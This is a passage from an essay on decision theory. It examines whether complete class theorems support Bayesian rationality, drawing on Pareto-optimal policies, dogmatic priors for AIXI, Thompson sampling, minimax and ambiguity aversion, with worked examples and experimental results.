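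Critch then lets the parties disagree about the facts. Each of them judges the robot's policy by their own probabilities, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both by their own lights. Such a policy can't keep the weights fixed. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the starting weights, and $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to what the robot observed, Alice's new weight is

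$$w_A' = \frac{w_A P_A(o)}{w_A P_A(o) + w_B P_B(o)}.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, and Alice gave an event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gave it 0.2. If the event happens, Alice's weight becomes 0.8 and Bob's becomes 0.2. If they gave a second event the same probabilities, Alice's weight rises to about 0.94 if it happens and returns to 0.5 if it doesn't.

In the cake example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Their weights start equal, and the weight of whoever is right rises to 0.9. This is above 2/3, so that person gets the whole cake. The parties are in effect betting on the colour. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. With fixed weights, at least one of them can expect no more than 20.

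The formula is Bayes's theorem, and the weights behave like probabilities for an invented variable with two values. One value means that the world works as Alice thinks and her utility is the right one to pursue, and the other means the same for Bob. Critch calls this variable "merely a fiction", and the weights are not anyone's beliefs about the cake.

One objection is that Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because they disagree about the facts. Whatever the colour, their utilities add up to 30 after the bet and 40 after a split. The bet is better than the split for Alice only if the probability of "red" is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no single probability makes it better for both. Critch assumes that they know each other's opinions and still disagree, so their agreement is informed, but that does not make both of them right.

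A later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), uses the stricter definition of Pareto optimality that matches admissibility. It still states that any policy maximising a weighted sum is Pareto optimal, which can fail when a weight is zero. This is the same mistake as calling every Bayes rule admissible.

These theorems assume that each person already has a utility function, and Critch's also assumes that each has probabilities, so they can't show that an individual should be Bayesian. For groups, Critch's result counts against the ordinary Bayesian picture of an agent with one set of beliefs and one fixed set of values.

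Weighted averages can also combine the views of advisers who share losses but have different priors. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi recommend averaging the advisers' priors instead of their decision rules. In the machine example, suppose one adviser has a prior of 0.1 for "broken" and always runs the machine, while another has a prior of 0.9 and always stops it. Following the test dominates a coin toss between their rules, and it is the Bayes rule for the average of their priors, 0.5. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi require that if two separate groups of advisers both favour one rule over another, the combined group must too. They prove from this requirement that the combined prior must be a weighted average of the highest-ranked advisers' priors. But they assume the complete class theorem, so their result doesn't support the theorem.

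### Predicting a sequence forever

Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proved a complete class theorem for a forecaster who sees symbols one at a time and gives probabilities for the next one, without end. A state is a probability law $\mu$ for the whole infinite sequence, and the set of possible laws may be anything at all. After $n$ symbols, the total loss of a forecaster $\rho$ is

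$$L_n(\mu,\rho) = E_\mu\!\left[\log_2 \frac{\mu(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\rho(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\right],$$

the average number of bits lost by not knowing the law. The risk is the loss per symbol in the long run.

A *mixture* forecaster gives positive weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ to a finite or countable list of laws and updates the weights by Bayes's theorem. If the $k$th law is true, the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ however long the sequence, so the loss per symbol shrinks to zero. Even if the true law's weight is one in a million, the total loss is at most 20 bits.

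Ryabko proved that for any forecaster, there is a mixture of laws from the set whose total loss after $n$ symbols exceeds the forecaster's by at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits, whichever law in the set is true. After a million symbols, this is about 160 bits, or less than 0.0002 bits per symbol. The mixture's long-run average loss is therefore no higher than the forecaster's under any law in the set, so the Bayes mixtures form an essentially complete class. The proof builds the mixture directly instead of finding a hyperplane, so the theorem resembles Wald's more in its conclusion than in its method.

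This result avoids the conditions that limited the infinite versions of Wald's theorem. The set of laws need not be compact, and the priors are proper and cover only countably many laws. But it applies to only one loss function, and the long-run average ignores any cumulative loss that grows more slowly than the sequence's length. All mixtures of the same countable list have zero risk under the laws on that list, whatever their weights.

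Often no forecaster is admissible. Suppose any infinite sequence of zeros and ones is possible, and a forecaster always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. It loses one bit per symbol on every sequence. A half-and-half mixture of this forecaster and one that is certain every symbol will be 1 loses at most one bit in total if every symbol is 1. On any other sequence, the mixture loses at most one bit more in total than the original forecaster, which doesn't change the long-run average. The mixture therefore dominates the original, and adding a forecaster that is certain of another sequence can improve the mixture in the same way.

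Ryabko shows that this happens whenever no forecaster can bring the loss per symbol to zero under every law in the set. When some forecaster can, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias, that forecaster is admissible.

This is a problem for the argument from dominance to Bayesian rationality, because nobody can obey a rule against using dominated forecasters if every forecaster is dominated. A defender can instead advise choosing from an essentially complete class. But such a class is only guaranteed to contain a mixture at least as good as the forecaster one already has, and there is no reason to switch to a mixture that is only equally good.

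The theorem also assumes that the true law belongs to the set. If the true law may lie outside the set, the aim is instead to do nearly as well as the best forecaster in the set. Ryabko gives cases in which some forecaster achieves this, but every Bayesian mixture of the set's members falls short by an amount per symbol that never shrinks to zero. Ryabko advises making the set large enough to contain the truth, even if no forecaster can then bring the loss per symbol to zero.

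## How much behaviour is excluded if any prior is allowed?

Suppose an agent estimates an unknown quantity $\theta$ from a noisy reading and always answers 3, whatever the reading is. This rule is admissible under squared error loss. Its risk is zero when $\theta$ is exactly 3, so any rule that dominated it would also need zero risk there, and would have to answer 3 for practically every reading that could occur. If the noise is normally distributed, the same readings can occur whatever $\theta$ is, so the other rule would answer 3 in every other state too and would be the same rule.

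Always estimating 3 is a Bayes rule under only one prior, which puts all its probability on $\theta = 3$. This follows from the earlier formula for the overall density $m$ of the reading, $m'(x) = m(x)(E[\theta \mid x] - x)$. If the posterior mean is always 3, $m$ must be a normal density with mean 3 and variance 1, which is the density of readings when $\theta$ is certain to be 3. No reading changes the beliefs about $\theta$ of an agent with this prior.

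Always answering 3 has a lower risk than reporting the reading if $\theta$ is between 2 and 4, but at $\theta = 100$ its risk is 9,409 instead of 1, and taking more readings doesn't reduce it. This rule is admissible, but some rules that statisticians use are not. In large normal samples, the median's risk is about 57% higher than the mean's in every state, so the median is inadmissible. When there are three or more quantities to estimate, the James–Stein estimator dominates reporting the readings, yet answering 3 for every quantity remains admissible.

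A statistician might still prefer the median, because a few extreme readings affect it much less than they affect the mean. This amounts to suspecting that the noise isn't normal. If the states include noise with heavy enough tails, the mean no longer dominates the median. Similarly, after states were added in Demski's version of the machine example, going against the test was no longer dominated.

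### A test that may be wired backwards

With the original two states of the machine example, dominance excludes every lottery except those on two edges of the rhombus. Now suppose that someone may have wired the test backwards, so that it reads "fail" with probability 0.8 if the machine is fine and 0.2 if it is broken. This gives four states, with the following risks.

| Rule | Fine, correct wiring | Broken, correct wiring | Fine, backwards wiring | Broken, backwards wiring |
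|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go against the test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 2, so every rule and every lottery has an average risk of 0.5 under a uniform prior. Every rule is therefore a Bayes rule for a full-support prior, and no rule dominates any other.

Whether one rule dominates another does not depend on how likely the backwards wiring is, but a Bayesian's choice between rules depends heavily on it. An agent that gives the backwards wiring a probability of 1%, and thinks the machine equally likely to be fine or broken in either case, has an average risk of 0.206 if it follows the test, 0.794 if it goes against it, and 0.5 if it ignores it. Going against the test is a Bayes rule only for agents that think the wiring is at least as likely to be backwards as correct.

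Carlsmith gives a general version of the problem, which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. Someone at a desk could stab a pencil into their eye. In one possible world, gods are watching and will give the greatest possible reward for doing so. Any plan that leaves some chance of not stabbing does worse in that world, so no plan dominates the one that stabs for certain. The same argument works for any act after any observation. Carlsmith suspects that with enough strange worlds every plan may be undominated, though he still counts the theorem in favour of expected utility because dominance excludes a good deal in small examples.

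### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Carlsmith's suspicion has been proved for reinforcement learning, where an agent acts repeatedly and collects rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal if the agent might be in any computable environment.

At each step, the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An *environment* gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, and corresponds to a state. A policy picks an action after every possible history. Its *value* in an environment is its expected reward, averaged over time with weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that sum to 1. The corresponding risk is 1 minus the value.

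Let $\pi$ be any policy, and suppose a rival $\tilde\pi$ dominates it. The two have different values in some environment, so they act differently after some history that both could produce. Let $k$ be the step at which they differ, and let $\alpha$ be the action $\pi$ takes there. Some of the weight must fall on step $k$ or later, because otherwise the difference could not affect the value.

Now construct an environment $\mu$. For the first $k-1$ steps it replays the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes $\alpha$, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it takes any other action, it receives 0 forever. Both policies reach step $k$ with the same rewards, and from there $\pi$ gets everything and the rival gets nothing:

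$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \dots > 0.$$

The rival does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call $\mu$ a "buddy environment" of $\pi$. A rival could do better than $\pi$ in every environment anyone takes seriously and still fail to dominate it, because of $\mu$.

The environment $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it has to store only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, since it only has to count up to $k$ and remember whether the agent took $\alpha$. Allowing only finite-state environments therefore doesn't save the principle if the internal state can be hidden from the agent.

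Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that randomise. If $\pi$ and a rival policy differ after some history, $\pi$ takes some action with a higher probability than the rival does, and the buddy environment rewards that action.

This result made an earlier one less significant. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) had shown that the admissibility of Bayes rules for full-support priors carries over to reinforcement learning. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. The condition is necessary, but an agent that repeats the same action forever also meets it.

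### A prior for any policy

Leike and Hutter also constructed priors that make AIXI follow a policy of their choice. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises expected reward under a *universal prior*, which gives every computable environment a positive weight.

Let $\xi$ be the average of all these environments under some universal prior, and let $\pi$ be any computable policy. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from $\pi$. The *dogmatic prior* mixes $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. It has full support because every environment keeps some weight through $\xi$.

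While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no evidence shifts their relative weights. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both. If that value is above $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ would take. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any departure will bring zero reward forever, and it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so.

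If the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps, the exception for low expected rewards disappears. There are finitely many histories of that length, and $\pi$ has a positive expected value after each of them, so one can choose an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any policy there is a universal prior under which the policy's action is the only optimal one at every step it can reach. This is stronger than admissibility, because it means that some Bayesian with a full-support prior would have to choose that policy.

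They found another prior that makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all policies. Each environment first scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random bits, and all strings are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward. This is similar to the backwards test, where a uniform prior over wirings made the reading useless.

A Bayesian with a dogmatic prior can do worse than chance. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, the agent follows it, even though tossing a coin would get half of the bits right. A Bayesian's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, so the agent correctly expects to be wrong two thirds of the time, but it keeps following $\pi$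 because it expects any change to make its results worse.

On a row of slot machines, a dogmatic prior can likewise keep an agent on any machine that pays something. The choice of prior also affects a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which is an agent's value averaged over a universal prior, or 1 minus its Bayes risk. With a suitable prior, the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

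### Restricting the states

A defender can exclude strange states, such as the one in which the test is wired backwards. If the agent knows that the wiring is correct, going against the test is dominated again. But the theorem doesn't supply this knowledge, and the agent has to be certain of it. A Bayesian can give backwards wiring a probability of 1% and still follow the test, whereas someone who relies on dominance alone has to rule it out altogether, which is a stronger opinion about the wiring than most priors contain.

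For agents that act repeatedly, the obvious states to exclude are environments in which one mistake is irreversible. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent sees the environment's current condition, such as the position on a board, and the next condition depends only on the current one and the agent's action. Hutter calls the process *ergodic* if some policy visits every condition infinitely often. An ergodic process has no traps, because the agent can always get out of any part of it.

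Hutter proved that in a set of ergodic processes, a Bayesian with any full-support prior does as well in the long run as if it had known the true process, provided it looks far enough ahead. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the highest possible value in environment $\nu$, let $\mu$ be the true environment and $w_\mu$ its prior weight, and write $B$ for the Bayesian's policy and $E$ for some policy that explores. Then

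$$w_\mu (V^*_\mu - V^B_\mu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu (V^*_\nu - V^B_\nu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu (V^*_\nu - V^E_\nu).$$

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, and the second because $B$ has the highest weighted value. If $E$ falls short by at most $\Delta$ in every environment, the Bayesian falls short by at most $\Delta/w_\mu$ in the true one. So if some policy can learn to do well in every environment in the set, the Bayesian does too.

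In ergodic processes, $E$ can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps and then do whatever looks best. If the set is finite, $E$'s average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. The Bayesian's guarantee is weaker when the prior gives the truth a low weight. If the weight is one in a million, the bound is a million times larger, and it takes $10^{18}$ times as many steps to compensate.

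The condition on how far ahead the agent looks is also demanding. Most work on reinforcement learning multiplies the weight on rewards by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, half the remaining weight always falls on a period of about 69 steps. Hutter's theorem requires this period to grow without limit, as it does if step $k$ has a weight proportional to $1/k^2$. At step 1,000, half the remaining weight then falls on the next 1,000 steps. In his thesis, Leike points out that if the period stays bounded, a prior similar to the dogmatic one can trap a Bayesian even in ergodic processes. The agent could eventually recover from a mistake in such a process, but it gives little weight to rewards that far ahead.

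Leike and Hutter mention an exception. An agent that cares only about its next reward learns to predict sequences, whatever its universal prior, because if it expects a dogmatic policy's next prediction to be wrong, it has nothing to lose by making a different one.

### Restricting the prior

According to *On Experiments*, picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior. If so, advice to be Bayesian rules out only the behaviour that the accompanying restrictions on the prior rule out. Training might supply an AI system's prior, but that depends on the system. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for restrictions that would apply to any agent.

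One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives each environment a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs 20 more bits than another is initially about a million times less probable. A world with gods who reward eye-stabbing presumably needs extra code, so it starts with a low weight. Hutter justifies these weights by Occam's razor, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes them as "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory motivates them from first principles.

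But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A translator of fixed length converts programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. The choice of machine is therefore fairly harmless for pure prediction. On a computable sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor that uses these weights is at most a fixed multiple of $K$, and a different machine can add only a bounded number of errors. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily high for any particular sequence.

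Leike and Hutter showed that agents that act have no such protection. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad result never finds out what the action would have done.

The dogmatic prior can come from a universal machine that is closely related to an ordinary one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ordinary machine's programs need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$. Requiring short translators in both directions would therefore exclude machines built around complicated policies, but not one built around "do nothing", which takes very little code. Leike and Hutter add that the problem remains, because someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another,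 but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

*From AGI to ASI* also defines precisely how AIXI is optimal, in that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Every Bayesian is optimal in this sense under its own prior, including the one that gets a third of its bits right. Simplicity weights exclude a lot of behaviour once the machine is fixed, but the defence then depends on the choice of machine, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one.

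Another candidate is *maximum entropy*, which selects the most spread-out prior consistent with what the agent knows. If the agent knows nothing relevant, this is the uniform prior, and the result depends on how one lists the states. With two states, the machine is broken with probability 1/2, and the agent should follow the test. With four states, maximum entropy gives the prior under which every rule has an average risk of 0.5. If the agent also knows that at most 1% of tests are wired backwards, it should again follow the test, with an average risk of 0.206. In the four-state case, then, maximum entropy favours following the test only because the agent knows this constraint. Without some constraint, maximum entropy also gives no answer for the list of all computable environments, because no uniform prior exists on an infinite list.

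### The exchange between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that the complete class theorem gives statisticians little guidance. Steinhardt granted that, with unlimited computing power, one could replace any dominated rule with a better Bayesian one, but the replacement might still perform badly. In Steinhardt's terms, the theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian, and a statistician would do better with a rule close to the global optimum than with a poor local optimum.

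Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, replied that Bayesianism is meant to be a background theory of knowledge, not a set of algorithms, and that it should explain why a frequentist algorithm works when it does. In a later comment he added that if every local optimum is Bayesian, non-Bayesian rules must give answers that are wrong in some way. He would accept Steinhardt's criticism if no realistic algorithm could find the better Bayesian rule, which would make it like advice to buy the winning lottery ticket. He also said that he understood this theorem less well than the other arguments for Bayesianism, and that his own reasons were closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

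Steinhardt answered that many of the local optima would be horrible. Another commenter objected that if some Bayesian method beats every non-Bayesian one, the best method must be Bayesian. The reply was that this doesn't identify the best method, because there are infinitely many priors to choose from.

Leike and Hutter's later theorem supports Steinhardt. Yudkowsky's argument requires some rules to be dominated. With two states, a rule that goes against the test is dominated, because another rule does better whichever state holds. That is no longer true once the test might be wired backwards, and the theorem shows that no policy is dominated across all computable environments.

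Steinhardt's alternative was to bound *regret*, the difference between an agent's total loss and that of the best adviser in hindsight. Suppose a bettor hears $N$ people's advice before each of $T$ horse races, and the loss on each race is between 0 and 1. The bettor can give each adviser a weight, bet according to the weighted average, and reduce the weights of advisers who lose. A standard bound on the regret is $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$, whatever the results of the races. With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 322, or 0.03 per race. Steinhardt notes that if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the winner, the corresponding method is ordinary Bayesian updating.

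This standard excludes some rules that dominance doesn't. For example, always backing horse 3 is undominated if horse 3 might win every race, but in other sequences of races it does worse than a good adviser by a fixed amount per race. The bettor still has to choose which advisers to listen to, and can still do badly if they are all bad, because the bound only compares the bettor with those advisers.

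### Standards for agents that can fall into traps

Unlike bets on a horse race, which don't affect the result, a reinforcement learner's actions can affect everything that follows. Suppose that in one environment, choosing A first gives a reward of 1 on every step and choosing B first gives 0 on every step, and that in another environment these rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the two environments. So no policy can guarantee low regret per step in every computable environment.

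Leike's thesis compares several standards and finds that only *asymptotic optimality* is achievable, does not depend on a prior and still excludes some policies. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its value from the current step onwards approaches the highest value still possible. This standard excludes the agent that gets a third of its bits right. Laurent Orseau proved that it also excludes every Bayes-optimal policy, whatever the prior.

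Orseau calls the reason the "good enough effect". Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and exploring has so far given only zeros. A Bayesian eventually expects more reward from the safe action than from exploring further, so it stops exploring. In another environment with the same history up to that point, further exploration leads to a reward of 1 forever. The Bayesian stops exploring there too, so it never finds this out and keeps getting 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes AIXI's failure to learn optimal behaviour to bad universal priors, but Orseau's theorem applies to good ones as well.

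*Thompson sampling* does meet the standard, on average over its random choices. The agent draws an environment at random from its updated probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It updates like a Bayesian but doesn't maximise expected reward. Leike proved that the agent's regret per step shrinks to zero if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions.

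Asymptotic optimality can be a dangerous goal when an agent can't recover from its mistakes. To achieve it, the agent has to try everything that might lead to a better reward, including traps. Once it is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, it counts as optimal. Its performance over any finite period, however long, doesn't affect whether it is asymptotically optimal.

Even without traps, exploring can lose more reward than it gains. In an example from the thesis, with specific numbers added here, an agent has 100 plays on 101 slot machines. The first machine always pays 0.99. One of the other 100 always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian who thinks each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one that pays 1 stays with the first machine and earns 1 less than the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the one that pays 1, so it earns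 about 50 less.

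## Does the theorem rule out minimax and other non-Bayesian rules?

Unlike Thompson sampling, the best-known rivals to Bayesian decision-making do not use a single prior. They are the minimax rule, which Wald suggested for problems without a known prior, and *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. Under Wald's assumptions, anything that either kind of agent chooses in a single decision problem is also a best choice for some Bayesian. Their behaviour can differ from a Bayesian's when they make several decisions separately or can't commit to the result of a lottery.

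### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tried a version of it on students. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. A second holds 100 balls that are each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The experimenter draws one ball from each urn, and the student bets on white, green or yellow to win a prize. Of 58 students who read a plain description of the bets, 26 chose white. No Bayesian would choose white, because the probabilities of green and yellow add up to 1, so at least one of those bets has a 50% or better chance of winning, while white has a 49% chance.

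Economists have built many models that allow this choice. In *maxmin expected utility*, a model Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the agent has a set of priors and judges each option by the prior that makes it look worst. If the set runs from a 40% to a 60% chance of green, the agent treats a bet on green as having a 40% chance of winning. It does the same for yellow, so it prefers white. The agent is a Bayesian if the set contains only one prior, and follows the minimax rule if it contains every possible prior.

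The statistician Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in the same year. An agent that dislikes the unknown urn can toss a fair coin and bet on green for heads and yellow for tails. With a loss of 1 for failing to win, the risks are as follows.

| Bet | Risk if the ball is green | Risk if the ball is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Green | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between green and yellow | 0.5 | 0.5 |

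The coin toss dominates white, just as it dominated the safe action in Demski's example. Neither green nor yellow dominates white by itself.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, drew the general conclusion that someone who follows Wald's approach, a "Waldian", may have preferences that don't fit any single prior, yet always chooses as a Bayesian could. In the standard models of ambiguity aversion, an agent never chooses an option when another available option is better in every state. If lotteries are among the options, the agent therefore never chooses anything that a lottery beats in every state, and by the separation argument each remaining option is a Bayes rule for some prior.

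In the urn example, agents with different preferences can make the same choice. A maxmin agent that considers every mix of green and yellow possible strictly prefers the coin toss to both of the bets it might lead to. A Bayesian never has that preference, but one who thinks green and yellow equally likely is indifferent between the three options and may also toss the coin. An observer who sees only what each agent picks from the full list can't then tell them apart.

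### The least favourable prior

For minimax, one can say which prior the agent appears to have. In a finite problem with lotteries, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

$$\min_\delta \max_s R(s,\delta) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_\delta r(\pi,\delta).$$

The left side, $V$, is the lowest worst-case risk that any rule achieves. On the right, Nature picks a prior first, and the agent replies with the best rule for that prior. A prior $\pi^*$ is *least favourable* if it maximises the average risk of this best reply.

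Let $\delta^*$ be a minimax rule. Its risk never exceeds $V$, so its average risk under $\pi^*$ is at most $V$. By the equation, no rule has an average risk below $V$ under $\pi^*$. The minimax rule therefore minimizes average risk under $\pi^*$, which makes it a Bayes rule for that prior.

In the machine example with the original test, the least favourable priors are those from 0.2 to 0.8, for which following the test is the Bayes rule. Under any other prior, some rule has an average risk below 0.2.

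With infinitely many states, there may be no least favourable prior. For example, using a single normal observation as the estimate of its mean is minimax, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any proper prior. Under the increasingly flat priors in Blyth's method, the Bayes risk approaches the minimax risk but never reaches it.

Dominance does rule out some minimax choices when rules tie on worst-case risk. Suppose we add a third state, in which the factory has burned down and every rule has a risk of 1. Every rule then has a worst-case risk of 1, so minimax permits going against the test. That rule is a Bayes rule for someone certain of the fire, but following the test dominates it. A minimax agent needs some further principle to break such ties.

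### Two decisions about one machine

The equation gives one prior for one decision problem, and a different problem may need a different prior. Suppose the agent has no test and stops the machine with probability $p$. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the agent's risk is $p$ if the machine is fine and $1-p$ if it is broken, so the minimax choice is $p = 0.5$. A Bayesian would toss a coin here only if running and stopping had equal expected losses, which requires a prior of exactly 1/2 on "broken".

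Now suppose that the loss from running a broken machine is 4. The risks become $p$ and $4(1-p)$, and the larger one is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.8$. A Bayesian is indifferent between the two actions only if $4q = 1-q$, or $q = 1/5$. The agent's apparent probability of "broken" has dropped from 1/2 to 1/5 because the loss increased, even though the agent has learned nothing about the machine.

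Suppose running a broken machine incurs a loss of $c$ and stopping a working one incurs a loss of 1. The minimax agent stops the machine with probability $c/(1+c)$, which fits only a prior probability of $1/(1+c)$ that the machine is broken. When $c = 99$, the agent stops the machine 99% of the time, which a Bayesian might do only if they thought it 99% likely to be working. As $c$ rises, the agent stops the machine more often, yet the prior that fits its behaviour makes the machine more likely to be working. This happens because the least favourable prior has to make the two actions equally bad. A Bayesian with a fixed prior of 1/2 is indifferent when $c = 1$ and always stops the machine when $c = 4$.

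An observer who sees the agent's actions but not its lotteries would usually miss the shift. Stopping the machine at low stakes and running it at high stakes fits no single prior, but the agent does this only 10% of the time if its two lotteries are independent. Each of the other three combinations fits a range of priors.

A related rule, *minimax regret*, subtracts the lowest achievable loss in each state before applying minimax. Minimax choices can depend on harm that the agent can't prevent. If a broken machine adds a loss of 3 whatever the agent does, then in the low-stakes problem the risk in the broken state is always at least 3, so the minimax agent stops the machine for certain to keep the worst case as low as possible. With the 3 subtracted, the agent tosses a coin again. But in the two original decisions, the lowest achievable loss is already zero in both states, so minimax regret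 leads to the same lotteries as minimax, and its apparent prior also changes with the stakes.

Someone who thinks rational agents act like Bayesians can reply that the two decisions should be treated as one problem. Suppose the agent faces both while the machine is in the same state, and its total loss is the sum of the two losses.

| Plan for both decisions | Risk if fine | Risk if broken |
|---|---|---|
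| Separate minimax lotteries | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Run in the first, stop in the second | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The second plan is better by 0.3 in both states. A minimax agent that plans for both decisions at once chooses it, because every other plan has a risk above 1 in at least one state. The plan is a Bayes rule for any single prior from 1/5 to 1/2, so the agent's choices no longer require a prior that shifts between decisions.

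The single prior thus comes from treating all the decisions as one problem, and that step needs its own defence. In this example, avoiding dominated plans is a good reason to take it, because an agent that decides separately has an expected loss 0.3 higher in every state. The reason doesn't extend to decisions about unrelated facts. If the two decisions concern different machines, there are four states, and the separate lotteries are also the minimax plan for the combined problem. A Bayesian could choose the same lotteries by giving the first machine a probability of 1/2 of being broken and the second a probability of 1/5, which are consistent beliefs.

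To take the step in general, an agent would have to know in advance every decision it will face. Its apparent prior would also depend on what those decisions are, whereas a Bayesian's prior does not. With one low-stakes decision and two high-stakes ones about the same machine, the only least favourable prior is 1/5. With two low-stakes decisions and one high-stakes one, it is 1/2. An agent that plans its whole life by minimax therefore has a single apparent prior for that life, but it would have had a different one if it had expected different stakes.

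Kuzmics extended the result to sets of decision problems in an earlier working paper, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (2014). If people can choose by lottery, common experimental designs can test at most whether they evaluate lotteries with known odds by expected utility. This can hold only if people choose for the whole set of problems at once, as the two decisions about the machine show.

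Some people seem to combine their choices in this way. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, offered bets on a chip drawn from one of two bags. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held two chips of unknown colours. Winning paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one. When subjects made a single choice, betting on a colour they had picked themselves, 50% chose the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die decided which bet counted. Picking the unknown bag both times then gives a 50% chance of winning the larger prize, whichever chip is drawn. Only 25% to 29% of these subjects picked the known bag for both colours.

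Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the experiment as one problem and used the die to hedge, while the other half considered each choice separately. Many experiments pay subjects for one randomly selected choice, so they may underestimate how common ambiguity aversion is.

### Coins, commitment and timing

The theorem depends on lotteries being available. Without them, ambiguity aversion can visibly change an agent's choice even in a single decision. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two states. A safe action has a payoff of 1/3 in both, while two risky actions each give 1 in a different state and 0 otherwise (higher is better). As with Demski's safe action, no Bayesian who cares only about the average payoff takes the safe action here, but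 a sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent may.

A sufficiently risk-averse Bayesian may do the same. An observer therefore has to know how the agent treats known risks before concluding that ambiguity is the cause. Ellsberg's urn avoids this problem because every bet has the same prize, so only the chance of winning matters.

The agent needs to be able to commit itself to the coin's result, as well as having a coin. Once the coin lands heads, the agent in Ellsberg's problem holds a bet on green, which it likes less than a bet on white. Kuzmics and colleagues describe an agent that would then want to keep tossing and might end up betting on white.

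The same problem arises with the machine's test, even though the original minimax plan involves no coin. Before the reading arrives, that plan is to follow the test, with a risk of 0.2 in each state. After a "fail", an agent that applies minimax afresh still counts both states as possible, and a mistake in either carries a loss of 1. So it tosses a coin, and it does the same after a "pass", which means it ignores the test and has a risk of 0.5 in each state. The agent behaves like a Bayesian only if it keeps to its original plan.

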